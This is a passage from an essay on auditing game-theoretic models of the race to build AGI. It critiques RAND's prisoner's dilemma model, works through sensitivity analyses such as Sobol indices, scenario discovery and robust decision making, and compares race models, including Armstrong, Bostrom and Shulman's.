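A modeller can fill in every one of these forms and still have asked the wrong question. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, proposed "sensitivity auditing" to deal with this. The title comes from Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which a young man protests when a priest tries to confuse him with Latin. They think that mathematics can serve the same purpose in policy debates. Their seven rules, in plainer words, are:

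1. Check whether the mathematics clarifies the issue or only intimidates people.
2. Hunt for assumptions, above all those that nobody wrote down.
3. Look for uncertainty that someone has shrunk or inflated to suit a conclusion.
4. Find the assumptions on which the result depends before a critic does.
5. Let outsiders inspect the model.
6. Do the right sums, and not just the sums right. Who chose the question, and who loses from the way they put it?
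7. Vary all the uncertain inputs together, and report how far the answer moves.

A Dutch study of power lines illustrates the method. The government asked the national public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead lines would cause if the statistical link between the two were causal. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with a total of 110. Other researchers later found 35 assumptions in the calculation, not all of them explicit in the institute's report. They held a workshop where experts, including some from the institute, ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the result. The experts ranked first the assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the government had written into the question.

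The workshop also scored each assumption's "pedigree", meaning the quality of the evidence and methods behind it. The most influential assumptions had the weakest pedigree. The most troublesome ones were inside numbers the institute had borrowed from other fields, rather than in its own calculation. Models of AI competition also use borrowed numbers. The 15% chance of catastrophe in the four-worlds model draws on surveys of AI researchers, so it depends on how those researchers interpreted the question.

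Auditing can be misused. Tobacco companies exaggerated uncertainty to avoid regulation, as Saltelli and colleagues point out, and people can demand transparency just to slow a regulator down. Asking whose interests a model serves can also become an excuse for not reading it. The answer can suggest where to look for flaws, but the reader still has to check whether the model contains them.

### An audit of RAND's prisoner's dilemma

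Flood and Dresher were working at RAND, an American research organisation, when they devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Seventy-five years later three RAND researchers applied it to AGI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, are good subjects for an audit because they write out every equation and list their own simplifications. They assume that:

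- there are two countries, identical in everything that affects their payoffs;
- each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a "baseline" strategy and an "accelerated" one that is faster but gives less priority to reducing risk;
- exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI;
- both see the benefits and the risks in the same way;
- governments steer their companies, and can always speed up by moving resources away from safety.

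The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance is x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, best read as the chance of a disaster times the damage it would do. A country's average payoff is then:

| | Rival plays baseline | Rival accelerates |
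|---|---|---|
| **You play baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **You accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Against a baseline rival, accelerating improves your chance of being first by 0.5 − x and costs you c. It therefore pays when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If a rival accelerates, you incur c whatever you do, so you may as well accelerate too. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the inequality holds. If c is larger, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

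They give no numbers, so take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. At c = 10, two careful countries get 60 each, but a country that accelerates alone gets 66, so both accelerate and get 50 each. At c = 25, accelerating alone yields only 51, so restraint is stable if each country expects it of the other.

The formula doesn't quite support Abraham and colleagues' summary, which is that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. The inequality compares the risk with only a fraction of the first-mover advantage, because accelerating improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The advantage therefore has to be more than twice the risk, and in this example more than five times. With an advantage valued at 80 and a risk valued at 25, the game is still an assurance game, even though the benefits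 far outweigh the risks. A policymaker who reads only the summary will mistake games like this one for prisoner's dilemmas.

The hopeful half of the analysis relies heavily on shared perceptions. Suppose one country puts c at 10, the other puts it at 25, and each knows what the other thinks. The first will accelerate whatever happens, and the second, foreseeing this, will accelerate too, so one government that is relaxed about the danger is enough to start a race.

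Trust is necessary because the two countries choose at the same time. At c = 25, a country that moved first, in full view of its rival, would choose baseline because it could count on the rival to do the same. At c = 10, moving first would not help because the rival would take advantage.

When both countries choose "Baseline", one of them still develops AGI, so cooperation in this model means an unhurried race, not a pause. Abraham and colleagues mention the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, but that treaty bans a whole class of weapons, and the players in their model cannot agree to a ban.

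Abraham and colleagues describe a riskier type of AGI from the accelerated strategy and a safer type from the baseline strategy. Yet they subtract the full c from both countries' payoffs as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful country gets there first with the safer type. This assumption has the largest effect and is easy to miss. It is defensible if a reckless project can do harm before it loses, for example by bringing the great powers close to war. If c instead applies only when an accelerating country wins, joining a rival's race adds danger, because it removes the 0.3 chance that the careful country wins and nothing goes wrong. Accelerating against a racing rival then gains 16 − 0.3c, which is negative once c passes about 53. Above that level, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does.

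This third kind of game matters for policy. Abraham and colleagues point out that in every game they analysed, a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will, and they use this to argue for ways to verify that each side is holding back. In the third game, a country would hold back even if it believed its rival would accelerate. Two sources arrive at this game through assumptions that make a second racer add to the danger. Roussel and colleagues make catastrophe depend on a reckless winner, and they find a region where the third game occurs, which they call Safe Harmony. In a comment reply under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the philosopher who wrote the post notes that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, pausing would be the only equilibrium at high levels of risk.

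The result also depends on A being larger than B, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage for the country that comes second would change the game. If a country did better by coming second and copying the winner cheaply, restraint would again be its best choice whatever its rival did, but the game would still count as a coordination game under their inequality.

### The version with many rounds

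Abraham and colleagues know that countries don't decide once and for all, so they add a version with rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive. The countries then collect some interim returns from ordinary AI and go on. Each gets C if both play baseline and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets F. If each must stick to one strategy, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

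((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Cooperation is easier to sustain if the countries can react to each other. Under a "grim trigger", both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Suppose we use the earlier numbers with c = 10, leave out the interim returns and set p at 0.9. Holding back is then worth 60. A country that breaks the agreement has a 10% chance that AGI arrives in that round, which is worth 66 to it, and a 90% chance of ending up in a mutual race worth 50. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth 51.6 on average, so the agreement holds even though a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI were 90% likely in every round, breaking the agreement would be worth 64.4 and it would fail. A round here is in effect the time it takes to notice that a rival has sped up and to respond, so the agreement can fail if detection is too slow.

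Abraham and colleagues emphasise a different condition. They show that if p is high enough, cooperation can last as long as C exceeds D, meaning that careful development brings higher returns along the way. They offer no evidence that it does. In the safe–unsafe race game it brings lower returns, with 1.0 a round for two safe companies, 2.0 for two unsafe ones and 2.4 for a lone unsafe one. If we put those returns into the example with p at 0.9, cheating again yields more than cooperating, almost 70 compared with 69.

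### Is the model "mathematically neutral"?

Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral" several times, and describe it as an objective way for policymakers to discuss the issue. This description has some merit, because they assign no values to A, B, x or c. An official who fears China and one who fears extinction can both put in their own numbers and find out where they disagree. Abraham and colleagues also show their working, and nobody could make the criticisms above without it.

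But much depends on choices made before anyone picks a number. Because the only players are countries, the only remedies are agreements between countries. A model with several laboratories and a regulator in one country would have made domestic law the main remedy. Because "accelerated" means giving less priority to safety, no country can go faster by buying more chips, or become safer without slowing down. Abraham and colleagues discuss export controls in their introduction, but no player can impose them. The parameter c combines the misuse of AI, the loss of control over it and war between great powers, although these have different remedies.

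The title is not neutral either, because it names only one of the model's two regions. The preface suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until the countries have ways to coordinate that are based on common knowledge of the risks. That is a claim about which region the world is in now, but nobody has measured c.

A sensitivity auditor would also ask who framed the question. The research comes from RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, which initiated it independently. RAND funded it from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and Longview, and states that donors have no influence over findings. None of this counts against the algebra, but it helps explain why the players are governments, since a centre for geopolitics will naturally ask what governments should do about each other. The payoff table leaves out the people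 of every other country, who would also suffer the disaster.

Calling the model "mathematically neutral" is therefore misleading, although the phrase fairly describes the letters in its equations. A sensible response is to work through several models. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, does this for the same race. One extension adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and proliferation, which could give countries a reason to cooperate.

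### What disclosure can't do

Full documentation can be too long to help readers find a model's assumptions. An ODD description typically takes five to ten pages, and more than thirty for a complex model. Grimm and colleagues concede that these descriptions often end up in supplements, which reviewers may read less carefully or not at all. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) similarly argues that understanding a model takes more than having access to it.

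The safety model for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, in the United States, had 286 submodels. One input was the speed at which water seeps down through the rock, which the modellers put at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found that a form of chlorine from atmospheric bomb tests had reached the depth of the store. Water must have carried it down within decades, at about 3 metres a year. Any reader could have seen the modellers' range, but it was wrong because it assumed that the rock was uniform, when in fact it had cracks.

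Abraham and colleagues disclose a lot in a few pages. They list eleven simplifications that later work could change, including the number of players, equal payoffs, full information, simultaneous moves, the certainty that AGI will arrive, and the assumption that one reckless country is enough to produce the whole of c. For most of the eleven, they add that a change could alter the countries' strategies. That is true, but a reader still can't tell which simplifications to worry about.

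The certainty of AGI seems to be the boldest assumption on the list, but it can be relaxed without changing the condition for racing. If AGI had only a 40% chance of ever arriving, whatever the countries did, and both got nothing otherwise, every payoff in the one-shot game would shrink to 40% of its size and the condition would stay exactly the same. Changing the assumption about c, which looks like a technicality, produces a game in which neither country wants to race.

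## How much do the results depend on the chosen numbers?

A direct way to find out how much a numerical assumption matters is to change the number and run the model again. Sensitivity analysis does this systematically. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which researchers often confuse with it. An uncertainty analysis measures how widely a model's results spread when its inputs vary, while a sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause the spread. METR's plot of 40 runs of its forecasting model is an uncertainty analysis, so the plot alone doesn't show which input is most worth arguing about.

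### Changing one number

The simplest method is to change one parameter and hold the others fixed. In the safe–unsafe race game, the obvious candidate is the maximum risk, p, because it is the only number that Fernández Domingos and Han varied in their experiment. If each company again sticks to one action throughout a race of average length, your average payoff for any value of p is:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
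|---|---|---|
| **You always play safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **You always play unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

The borders between the four kinds of game come from comparing these entries in pairs, as Fernández Domingos and Han do in their supplement:

- Two racing companies do better than two safe ones if 68(1 − p) > 59, which means p < 1 − 59/68 ≈ 0.132.
- Racing is the best reply to a safe rival if 121.6(1 − p) > 59, which means p < 1 − 59/121.6 ≈ 0.515.
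- Racing is the best reply to a racing rival if 68(1 − p) > 5.4, which means p < 1 − 5.4/68 ≈ 0.921.

As p crosses three thresholds, the game changes from a deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma, then to an assurance game, and finally to one in which playing safe is always better. You can tell which game the companies are in from where p lies relative to these thresholds, without knowing its exact value.

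### Sensitive numbers and sensitive conclusions

Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the payoff from mutual racing by three quarters, from 27.2 to 6.8, but the game is an assurance game at both values. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.53 cuts that payoff by only 6%, from 34 to 32, but changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. The size of the change in a model's numbers therefore does not reliably show whether its conclusion has changed.

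Policymakers mostly need to know how much the conclusion depends on the chosen numbers. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), who introduce the *sensobol* software package for sensitivity analysis, ask whether the outcomes of the policy options can still be told apart once the uncertainty is taken into account.

The distinction also matters for designing experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned to compare maximum risks of 0.6 and 0.9, which fall in the same region. Their volunteers played unsafe about 56% of the time at both. The researchers added the 0.1 condition later because their model predicted a bigger difference at low risk.

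It would be too quick to say that the volunteers behaved alike because the game was of the same kind. When companies can also copy their rival's last move, 0.6 and 0.9 have different equilibria. Even with only the two fixed strategies, the amount of trust that restraint requires changes enormously. Suppose you believe that your rival will play safe with probability q. Playing safe is then your better choice if

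q > (62.6 − 68p) ÷ 53.6p

At p = 0.6 you need to be at least 68% confident in your rival, but at p = 0.9 about 3% is enough. The conclusion that trust decides the outcome holds at both values, but at 0.9 the companies no longer need a lot of it.

### What one-at-a-time tests miss

The table below shows what happens when p stays at 0.6 and the prize at 100, but two other numbers change. The cost of precautions for a safe company rises from 1 unit a round to 2. The chance of the race ending after each round, from the fifth onwards, falls from 0.2 to 0.0625, so the average race lasts 20 rounds. The last column shows what a company gains by racing against a safe rival instead of staying safe. Restraint is stable as long as that gain is negative.

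| Cost of precautions | Average rounds | Both safe | Racing against safe | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 59 | 48.6 | −10.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 50 | 48.6 | −1.4 |
| 1 | 20 | 70 | 59.2 | −10.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 59.2 | +9.2 |

The game is an assurance game in the first three rows and a prisoner's dilemma in the last. Someone who changes one number at a time will see only the first three rows. They will report that the game is always an assurance game, and that the length of the race hardly matters because more than doubling it moved the gain by only 0.4.

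This happens because extra rounds benefit safe companies only if they earn something by playing safe. At a cost of 1, two safe companies earn 1 unit each in every additional round, but at a cost of 2 they earn nothing. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Here the separate effects add up to about 8.6, while the joint effect is 19.6.

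Saltelli and Annoni used geometry to show how little one-at-a-time testing covers, in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If a model has three inputs, every combination of their values can be pictured as a point in a cube. The modeller starts at the centre and moves one input at a time to its highest and lowest values, while the others stay at the centre. This reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, and every point tested lies inside the ball that just touches the faces. The ball fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills only a quarter of one percent of the equivalent cube, and the method tests only points on ten lines through that ball.

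Whether anything interesting happens in the corners depends on the model. In a linear model nothing does, because each input has the same effect wherever the others are set. But few models are linear. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third used one-at-a-time methods, although fewer than one in ten of the models were clearly linear.

They also suggest why modellers keep changing one input at a time. If only one input changes, the modeller knows what caused any change in the results. Changing many inputs together is more likely to crash the program, which is annoying but exposes mistakes. It may also produce a range of results wide enough to embarrass the modeller.

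### Grids and random draws

A grid sweep reaches the corners by running every combination of a few chosen values. Han and colleagues swept two parameters of their evolutionary model, the setback risk and the speed of unsafe development. In that model the race has a finish line, and s is how many times faster an unsafe player gets there. When the race is short and the prize is large, the results fall into three zones:

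| Setback risk | Better for the group | What prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) | Safe | Safe |
| Between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) | Safe | Unsafe |
| Below 1 − 1/s | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The lower border comes from comparing two unsafe players with two safe ones. Two unsafe players finish s times sooner, so they earn the prize at s times the rate, but they keep it only with probability 1 − risk. They therefore do better than two safe players if s × (1 − risk) is more than 1.

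If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, a race with a setback risk of 0.6 is in the middle zone, where regulation would help the players themselves. If it is three times as fast, the middle zone's lower border rises to 0.67, and the same risk falls in the zone where Han and colleagues warn that regulation could reduce welfare. A regulator who knew the risk but not the speed therefore couldn't tell whether to act.

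Each number added to a grid multiplies the runs required. The safe–unsafe race game has seven adjustable numbers: the maximum risk, the prize, the sum that the companies divide each round, the cost of precautions, the speed of unsafe development, the minimum number of rounds and the chance of ending. Testing every combination of ten values for each would require ten million runs.

Monte Carlo simulation avoids this because the modeller can stop after a few thousand random draws, no matter how many inputs there are. If p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the other numbers keep their original values, about 13% of the runs will be deadlocks, 38% prisoner's dilemmas and 41% assurance games. In the remaining 8%, safe play is always better. Modellers often replace purely random numbers with sequences that cover the space of possible inputs more evenly.

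### Dividing up the variance

A modeller can use the same kind of runs to find out which inputs are responsible for the spread. The standard tools are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. They measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Write y for the model's output, xᵢ for the input of interest, V for variance and E for average. The first-order index is

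Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] ÷ V(y)

To calculate the first-order index of an input xᵢ, modelers fix xᵢ at one value and average the output over all the other inputs. They repeat this for every other value of xᵢ, then divide the variance of these averages by the total variance of the output. The result is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone discovered the true value of xᵢ, so an input with a high first-order index is a good target for further research.

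The total index also counts every interaction in which the input takes part:

Tᵢ = E[V(y | all inputs except xᵢ)] ÷ V(y)

The total index for an input xᵢ reflects how much the output varies when only xᵢ changes, averaged over all settings of the other inputs. If the index is close to zero, the modeller can set xᵢ anywhere in its range without much affecting the result.

If the four rows in the table above are equally likely, the gain from racing has a variance of 66.5. The average gain is −10.6 when precautions cost 1 and 3.9 when they cost 2. The variance of two equally likely numbers is the square of half the difference between them, so the variance of these averages is 7.25², or 52.6. The first-order index for cost is therefore 52.6 ÷ 66.5 = 0.79. The same steps give 0.10 for the length of the race. The remaining 0.11 comes from the interaction between the two inputs and counts towards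 both total indices, which are 0.90 for cost and 0.21 for length. So length, which seemed almost irrelevant in the one-at-a-time test, contributes to about a fifth of the variance.

These indices measure each input's effect on the payoff. To measure its effect on the conclusion, a modeller can set the output to 1 if the game is a prisoner's dilemma and 0 if it isn't. The output is 1 only in the last row, where both inputs are changed. Cost and length then each have a first-order index of 0.33 and a total index of 0.67. A modeller who ranked the inputs by their effect on payoffs would conclude that cost matters far more than length, but they matter equally in determining which game the companies are in.

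A model with ten inputs has 1,023 separate effects and interactions, so modellers usually calculate only the first-order and total indices. To estimate the total index of an input xᵢ, they run the model on a random set of inputs, then redraw only xᵢ and run it again. They repeat this with many random sets, take half the average squared difference between the paired results, and divide it by the variance of the model's output. For the seven numbers in the race game, a thousand random sets would require 1,000 initial runs, 7,000 runs with one number redrawn, and another 1,000 runs for the first-order indices, or about 9,000 runs instead of ten million.

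Puy and colleagues warn that variance can be a poor measure of uncertainty when results are lopsided or fall into separate clusters. Races tend to produce clusters because some competitors win and others lose. In a nine-round race between companies with fixed strategies, a company can only end up with 0, 5.4, 59, 68 or 121.6.

### Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

Scenario discovery is a method for finding out when a government's policy will go wrong, which a ranking of inputs doesn't show. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines a scenario as a set of future states of the world in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. A scenario in this sense is very different from a written story like *AI 2027*. The analyst chooses a policy and a goal, runs the model under many combinations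 of inputs and marks each run as a success or a failure. A statistical algorithm then searches for a simple description of the failures.

Suppose that a government fines any company it catches racing 100 units, payable even after a setback, and catches a racing company with probability d. The goal is to make mutual restraint stable. Racing against a safe rival now pays 121.6(1 − p) − 100d on average, and the policy fails if this is more than 59, which means

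d < 0.626 − 1.216p

If we sweep p and d from 0 to 1, the policy fails in 16% of the combinations. Scenario discovery algorithms typically describe such a region with a box, because boxes are easy to understand and remember. The box in which p and d are both below 0.4 contains 82% of the failures, and the policy fails in 83% of the cases inside it. A smaller box, with both below 0.3, consists almost entirely of failures but contains only 55% of them, so the analyst has to choose between capturing more of the failures and including fewer cases where the policy succeeds.

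The policy fails when disaster is fairly unlikely and the inspectors are weak. Anyone can see this from the inequality when there are only two inputs, but it could easily go unnoticed in a simulation with dozens. One possible repair is to double the fine, which halves the region of failure to 8%.

The number of failures also depends on how failure is defined. Some of these failures occur where p is below 0.132, a range in which both companies are better off racing. A regulator who cared only about the companies would not count them as failures, but one who also cared about bystanders might.

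### Choosing a policy without a best guess

Robust decision making, a method developed mainly at RAND, uses such searches to choose between policies. The analyst tests each policy across the full range of model runs, finds where it fails, tries to improve it, and then looks for a policy that does tolerably well in almost all of them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents the method as an alternative to planning around a best estimate of the future. Lempert (2002), in *A new decision sciences for complex systems*, had already argued that large sets of model runs let analysts compare policies systematically even when a model can't supply what traditional decision analysis requires.

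Consider three policies in the race game. With no policy, assume the companies race wherever mutual racing is an equilibrium. Inspection lets each company see that the other is playing safe, so they hold back wherever restraint is stable. A ban makes both play safe at any level of risk, but enforcing it costs each company 5 units. The table gives each company's average payoff:

| Maximum risk | No policy | Inspection | Ban |
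|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 54 |
| 0.30 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 54 |
| 0.50 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 54 |
| 0.60 | 27.2 | 59 | 54 |
| 0.90 | 6.8 | 59 | 54 |
| **Largest shortfall from the best policy** | 52.2 | 20.0 | 10.6 |

Someone whose best guess is 0.6 will choose inspection, but someone who doesn't trust any guess may prefer the ban, because it is never more than 10.6 units worse than the best available policy, while inspection can be 20 units worse. The ban is most useful at medium risks. At high risks, the companies are frightened enough to hold back once each can see the other doing so, but at medium risks they are not.

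Keeping the largest shortfall small is only one way to define "tolerably well". An analyst could instead look for a policy that reaches some acceptable level in most cases, or one that keeps options open. A robust policy can also do worse than the alternatives in some cases. If p really is 0.6, each company loses 5 units under the ban and gains nothing in return. Where people know the probabilities well, they have little reason to accept this loss and can choose the policy with the best average result.

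In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions, and warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. That seems right for AI competition, where governments may have to choose a policy long before anyone can measure the chance of disaster.

### Who chooses the ranges?

All these methods require somebody to choose the ranges, and nobody has measured those either. The Monte Carlo result above gave 38% prisoner's dilemmas and 41% assurance games because p ranged from 0 to 1. If the modeller had thought risks above 0.5 absurd and ended the range at 0.5, 74% of the runs would have been prisoner's dilemmas and none would have been assurance games. The percentages therefore reflect the modeller's opinion of p more than they describe the race.

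The choice also affects the ranking of inputs. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that the distributions assigned to the inputs can overturn that ranking. Modellers can also choose ranges to suit a conclusion, which is one of the things a sensitivity auditor looks for.

Choosing a range is a judgement, but this objection applies more strongly to a model that uses single numbers, because a single number is also a judgement and amounts to a range of zero width. Critics can at least dispute a published range and rerun the model with their own. If an honest range makes the results too wide to be useful, the reader should know that. Saltelli and colleagues quote a definition of pseudo-science as the case "where uncertainties in inputs must be suppressed lest outputs become indeterminate".

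The objection also applies less to thresholds than to percentages. The border at 0.515 doesn't depend on what anyone believes about p, so two people who disagree about the risk can both accept it and then argue about which side of it the world is on. Scenario discovery has the same advantage. Analysts first find the conditions in which a policy fails, and ask how likely those conditions are only afterwards, when people know what is at stake.

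A threshold still depends on the numbers the modeller held fixed while calculating it. If precautions reduce the payoff by 0.5 to 2 units a round and the average race lasts 5 to 20 rounds, the threshold of p = 0.515 moves between 0.46 and 0.66. Restraint is unstable at p = 0.3 and stable at p = 0.8 throughout these ranges, but whether it is stable at p = 0.55 depends on how much precautions reduce the payoff and how long the race will last.

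## Do the results survive a change in the model's structure?

Robustness analysis checks whether a result also holds in models with different rules, whereas sensitivity analysis keeps the rules and changes only the numbers. In the safe–unsafe race game, two obvious changes are to let a setback affect everyone and to have five companies instead of two.

Suppose that any company's setback wipes out both companies' payoffs, and that each company again sticks to one action. A safe company that loses to an unsafe one now keeps 5.4 × (1 − p), where p is the maximum risk. Two unsafe companies keep 68 × (1 − p)² each, because both have to avoid a setback. Racing is still the best reply to a safe rival below p = 0.515, and to a racing rival below 0.921. A company that races against a safe rival wins, so it already faced the whole risk, and the new harm to the loser doesn't affect its choice. A company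 with a racing rival is exposed to that rival's setback whatever it does, so this doesn't affect its choice either. Only the lowest border moves, from 0.132 to 0.069, so slightly more of the range is a prisoner's dilemma.

If five companies follow the original rule about setbacks and divide 10 units a round, each still gets 2 when all go at the same speed. Five safe companies average 20 + 9 = 29 each. A company that races against four safe ones gets 124.5 × (1 − p), so restraint is stable only if p is above 0.77. At a maximum risk of 0.6, two companies are in an assurance game but five are in a prisoner's dilemma. The number of companies, which few readers would think to question, therefore changes the game, while the rule that looked most questionable hardly affects the companies' incentives.

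### The intersection of independent lies

Robustness analysis comes from biology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) noted that a faithful model of interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and then they can't tell whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result on which the models agree a "robust theorem".

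Levins also gave an example of a result that fails the test. A standard equation for the growth of a population is

rate of change = r × x × (K − x) ÷ K

where x is the size of the population, K is the number that the environment can support and r is how fast the population can grow. In a changing environment, the equation implies that a higher r leads to a smaller population on average. This happens because r also controls how fast the population crashes when x is above K, which nobody intended when they defined it. If we subtract h × x for animals lost to predators, the population in a steady environment settles at K × (1 − h ÷ r), which rises with r. One added term is enough to reverse the conclusion.

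In 2006 the philosopher Michael Weisberg described the procedure in four steps. First, the modeller collects a varied group of models and checks whether they share a result. Second, the modeller looks for the common structure that produces it. Third, the modeller says what that structure represents in the world, which gives the claim that the result will follow if the structure is present and nothing interferes. Finally, the modeller looks for changes that break the result.

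Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models proves little. If we knew that one of the models was true, anything they all implied would also be true. But if they are all false, as Levins says, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence of anything. They may agree only because they share an assumption. Someone could build fifty versions of the race game with different prizes and speeds, and a company that finished behind would suffer no setback in any of them, because they all kept that rule.

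Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, maintained that an inference is more reliable when several models support it. From the start, his method had required those models to share an assumption. Agreement among them shows that a result follows from that assumption and doesn't depend on the models' simplifications, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* defends robustness analysis as a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough". *Socio-ecological webs* gives a more modest reading, that Levins never offered a method that guarantees true results.

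The modest reading suits AI competition better, because there is little evidence to check the shared assumptions against. Readers can still use Orzack and Sober's objection by listing what a group of agreeing models have in common and looking for a model that lacks it. The race games below differ enough for us to try this on the question of whether self-interested rivals must race.

### Cutting corners to win

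Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means capability matters more than risk-taking.

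No team can drop out, so the question is how many corners the teams will cut. Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

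s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is above 1, the teams take every precaution. So even in this model, rivals don't have to race if taking risks gains them little enough.

If teams know only their own capability, the weakest ones take the most risks. If they know everyone's, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, because it can afford to be careful only to the extent that the second team won't try to overtake it by taking more risk. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

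| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can make it safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak and therefore reckless.

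Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether knowing only their own is more dangerous than knowing everyone's depends on the model's other parameters, as the last two rows show. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. An adviser who took this literally would sometimes tell AI companies to hide their progress from each other.

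### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) thought that this result depended on two extreme assumptions. The first is that the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead. They replaced this with a chance of winning that rises with the lead, and called a race more "decisive" the more steeply that chance rises. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the case where decisiveness is infinite.

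When rivals learn each other's capabilities, some find they are far apart and compete less, while others find they are close and cut corners to get ahead. In a very decisive race, the second effect outweighs the first, so sharing this knowledge is more dangerous than each rival knowing only its own capability. In a less decisive race, the first effect is larger, and public knowledge is often safer. Rivals who know only their own capability can't tell where they stand, so they keep taking risks. Emery, Park and Trager's result overturns the case for keeping capabilities private, but not the finding that complete ignorance is safest. That finding has little practical use, since a company can hardly avoid learning something about its own capability.

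The other extreme assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues made overall safety a weighted sum of the winner's safety and the losers', and found that the race became more dangerous as the losers' weight increased. This is because losers tend to be the weaker players, who take fewer precautions, and because everyone can rely on the precautions of others.

This seems to contradict the comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which dangerous losers made restraint more attractive. In that comment's model, a second racer adds to the total danger and so has a reason to stay out. In the weighted sum, the weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to the losers takes responsibility away from the winner, and nobody can stay out. "Losers can cause disasters too" can describe either change to a model, so a reader has to check the equations to see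 which one the modeller made.

### Bargains between a leader and a laggard

In the models so far, rivals have nothing to offer each other. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) lets them trade. Its rivals accumulate knowledge over time, react to each other, and compete for a large reward that goes to the first to reach a major milestone. Some technologies turn out to harm everyone when first deployed. The leader can share some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technologies.

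Sharing knowledge can persuade a laggard to stop racing when money can't. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take it and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise.

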